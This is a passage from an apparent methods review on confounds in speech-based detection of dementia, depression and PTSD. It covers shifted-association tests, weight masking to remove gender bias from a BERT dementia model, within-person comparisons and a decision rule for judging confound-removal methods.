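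In the clinical notes, the training data had α = 0.4. When the test association was stronger in the same direction, the ordinary classifier had an average precision 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the one with back-door adjustment. With sentence embeddings, the adjusted classifier was 0.04 to 0.06 better at the other end of the range of test associations. Testing in only one direction could therefore have favoured either method, depending on the direction chosen.

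A model that relies on the confound performs worse as the confound's association with the label weakens and reverses, so its plot slopes. A flat line is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that has lost the signal entirely also produces one, at chance. A slope can also appear without a shortcut. For example, if an illness is easier to hear in women, the model may score higher on a test set in which most cases are women. Computing the AUC separately for men and women helps detect this, because sex cannot help rank two people of the same sex.

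### Masking weights in a dementia model

Sheng and colleagues used the confounding-shift test to evaluate their method of setting some of a network's weights to zero. Their dementia model was based on BERT, a pretrained language model, and used transcripts, not audio.

They used the last transcript from each of 290 people in the Pitt corpus and 394 interviews with 70 people from the Carolinas Conversation Collection. Dementia was only weakly associated with gender in both, with α about 1.1 in Pitt and 0.8 in the Carolinas collection. They created stronger associations by sampling, while keeping the proportion of women and the proportion of people with dementia at one half each. They trained each model at one value of α and tested it at 1/α. They also compared two ways of choosing which weights to remove.

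For the Extended Confounding Filter, they first trained the model to detect dementia, then continued training it to predict gender. This second stage used only healthy people's transcripts, so the model could not use signs of dementia to predict gender. They let only the final classification layer change at first, then also the layer below, and so on down to the layer that represents individual words. They recorded how much each weight changed, then returned to the dementia model and, in each affected part, set the 15% of weights that had changed most to zero.

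The Dual Filter, described earlier, lists the weights that changed most in a dementia model and those that changed most in a gender model, then removes the weights on both lists. One variant removed only the weights that were on the gender list but not the dementia list, and another removed every weight on the gender list.

An older version of the method treated only the final layer, which was not enough to remove the bias. Removing weights from the upper layers as well did little harm to dementia detection and sometimes improved it, but removing even a small share of the weights in the word layer changed the results drastically. With the Dual Filter, removing the whole gender list did more harm than removing either part alone.

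The result given earlier comes from the Pitt corpus with α = 0.2 in training and 5 in testing. Removing weights on both lists reduced the gap in false alarm rates between men and women from 0.23 to 0.03, while average precision fell by 0.03.

Comparing false alarm rates was sensible because, with such unequal rates of dementia, even a perfect model would label different shares of men and women as ill. The team therefore compared those shares only on a balanced test set, where the filters also narrowed the gap. But a gap in false alarms can shrink simply because a model raises fewer alarms, and a model that never raised one would have no gap. Sensitivity and false alarm rates for each gender would show whether that happened here.

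On a reversed test set, gender is misleading, so a model that stops using it should improve, as in the invented example. Instead, this model's average precision fell slightly. Removing the evidence of gender may also have removed some evidence of dementia, which is plausible because the removed weights had changed most for both tasks. The difference could also be chance, since the test set had only 150 examples.

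Duplicate examples were a particular problem at α = 0.2, because about 250 of the 600 training and validation examples had to come from only 57 healthy women. The study is therefore weak evidence that its removal method works, although it shows a good way to test one.

### When the illness changes the same features as the confound

Removal methods work best when the confound and the illness affect different features, but in depression they may affect the same ones. In *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics used to represent*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) took embeddings from software trained only to tell speakers apart, on recordings with no information about depression. They trained depression classifiers on these embeddings and tested them on new speakers. The table gives balanced accuracy for one type of network.

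| Input | DAIC-WOZ | Vocal Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Speaker embedding | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Identity leakage cannot explain the speaker embeddings' advantage, because no speaker was in both the training and test data. On Vocal Mind, a set of recordings from 514 people, a classifier using only age and sex also did worse than one using the embedding, with an F1 for depressed speakers of 0.16 compared with 0.34.

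The team also had repeated recordings of 65 people whose depression had changed. The more a person's severity score differed between two recordings, the less similar the embeddings were and the more often the software failed to recognise the speaker. If depression itself causes this, a network trained to hide identity will tend to discard some of the signs of depression. However, pairs with a large change in severity may also have been recorded further apart in time, with different microphone positions, or when the person had a cold in one recording. The trend is least certain for large changes, which matter most here, because few pairs had them.

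Dementia overlaps with age in a similar way. In *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate age from the speech of 2,928 Spanish speakers in five Latin American countries. About half were healthy, and most of the others had Alzheimer's disease. The estimates had a mean error of 9 years. The team subtracted each person's actual age from their estimated age and corrected for the tendency of such models to produce estimates too close to the average.

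Relative to their actual age, people with dementia sounded older than healthy people did. The effect sizes (Cliff's delta) for the patient groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.76, equivalent to AUCs of 0.67 to 0.88. The differences remained when the team matched people by age, sex and education, and when they tested the model on data from a country it had not been trained on.

The difference between a person's actual age and the age their speech suggests is important because it can be evidence of illness. Suppose two people are 70, and one has dementia and sounds 78. Matching by actual age keeps that eight-year difference, but adversarial training that hides every feature a network could use to estimate age may remove it. Jitter and shimmer, which change with both age and illness, were among the features in the speech clock.

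The overlap may be smaller in the voice alone, because the speech clock also used vocabulary, word choice and the amount people said. Language features separated patients from healthy people better than acoustic features did. Hernandez and colleagues warn against automatically subtracting the effects of sex, other illnesses and mood, because these may be part of how ageing affects speech. The warning is most convincing for mood and other illnesses, which dementia can cause. Sex is not a consequence of dementia, so balancing the groups by sex does not remove an effect of the disease.

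### Comparing people with themselves

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Let $x_{it}$ be a speech feature of person $i$ on day $t$ and $s_{it}$ the severity of that person's symptoms. A simple model is

$$x_{it} = a_i + b\,s_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $a_i$ contains everything stable about the person's voice and $\varepsilon_{it}$ everything else that varies from day to day. Subtracting each person's own average gives

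$$x_{it} - \bar{x}_i = b\,(s_{it} - \bar{s}_i) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar{\varepsilon}_i)$$

Comparing recordings of the same speaker removes the stable effects of sex, accent and native language. Age also hardly changes over a few weeks. This comparison doesn't require deleting identity from an embedding, so it can keep information about symptoms that overlaps with identity. If $b$, the coefficient relating changes in the feature to changes in symptoms, is still different from zero, the feature follows the symptoms and does more than distinguish between kinds of people.

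Some features fail this check even though they measure the speaker very consistently. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration. One of its datasets contains daily video diaries from responders to the World Trade Center attacks, with same-day ratings of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Averages of these features from separate sets of a person's recordings agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of at least 0.975, where 1 is perfect.

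Yet the features barely correlated with symptoms. Across 5,311 daily recordings, within-person correlations ranged from −0.031 to 0.037. Between people, the largest correlation with average severity was 0.151, for pitch, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The team had no record of participants' sex, so it could not rule out that differences between men and women produced this correlation. In DAIC-WOZ, where each participant gave one interview, no correlation with depression severity exceeded 0.044 in either direction.

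These results concern four simple features, so an embedding might still capture something they miss. Earlier research on the diaries found that people's language did follow their symptoms, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.30, so the daily ratings were not just noise. High reliability therefore does not prove validity, and Yeh and colleagues point out that using the same microphone every day can also make measurements more consistent.

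A smaller study, *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* (Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer relation between speech and depression severity. Over three weeks, 22 hospital patients with depression recorded themselves about 32 times each and rated their mood each time. When patients were more depressed, they paused for longer, spoke more slowly and varied their pitch more.

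These patients were undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, in which they stayed awake for about 36 hours to improve their mood quickly. This greatly changed their mood, but it also changed how tired they were, which can affect speech. They also received other treatment, and the task was to describe how they felt, so their words changed with their mood.

The result for pitch is especially uncertain. Wadle and colleagues cite an earlier study of 35 patients in which pitch varied more as depression improved. Later analyses of different speaking tasks from the same recordings found the opposite. Because the relation changes direction with the task, pitch variation is a poor basis for a general test.

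Comparing people with themselves over time does not remove confounds that change along with the illness. These include medication, sleep, time of day, practice with the task, a new phone and a move from hospital to home. Age becomes a confound again in slow diseases such as Parkinson's, because people get older as the disease progresses. Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping the phone and task the same, recording medication and sleep, and following healthy people over the same period.

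A feature that tracks changes in one patient's depression may be useless for diagnosing a stranger whose usual voice is unknown. Within-person comparisons are most useful for checking whether a diagnostic classifier's score moves in the right direction when a patient recovers or relapses.

### A decision rule

To judge a removal method, researchers should compare the model before and after removal on the same held-out speakers, using three tests:

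1. Train new probes to predict the confound, separately among cases and among controls.
2. Measure the AUC on a balanced or matched test set.
3. Measure the AUC at the training value of α, at 1 and at 1/α.

| Probes after removal | Balanced AUC after removal | AUC as α changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Same or higher | Steady | Accept the model |
| Near chance | Lower | Steady | Reject it, because signal was probably lost; try weaker removal, matching or reweighting |
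| Above chance | Same or higher | Steady | Accept it for detection, but not if the aim is to hide the trait |
| Any result | Any result | Falls as the association reverses | Reject it, unless separate AUCs for each sex explain the fall |

When the aim is accurate detection, the shifted test matters more than the probes, because a model can encode a trait without using it. If the balanced AUC is near chance both before and after removal, there was no detectable signal to preserve, and the model should be rejected regardless of the other test results.

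A small test set makes it hard to show that a classifier performs as well after the confound is removed. With 24 matched pairs, as in the COPD study, a loss of 0.1 in balanced AUC could easily go unnoticed. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, for example 0.03, and compute a paired confidence interval for the change. They can conclude that the signal survived only if the whole interval lies above −0.03. If it extends below that, an unacceptable loss is still possible, even when the change is not statistically significant.
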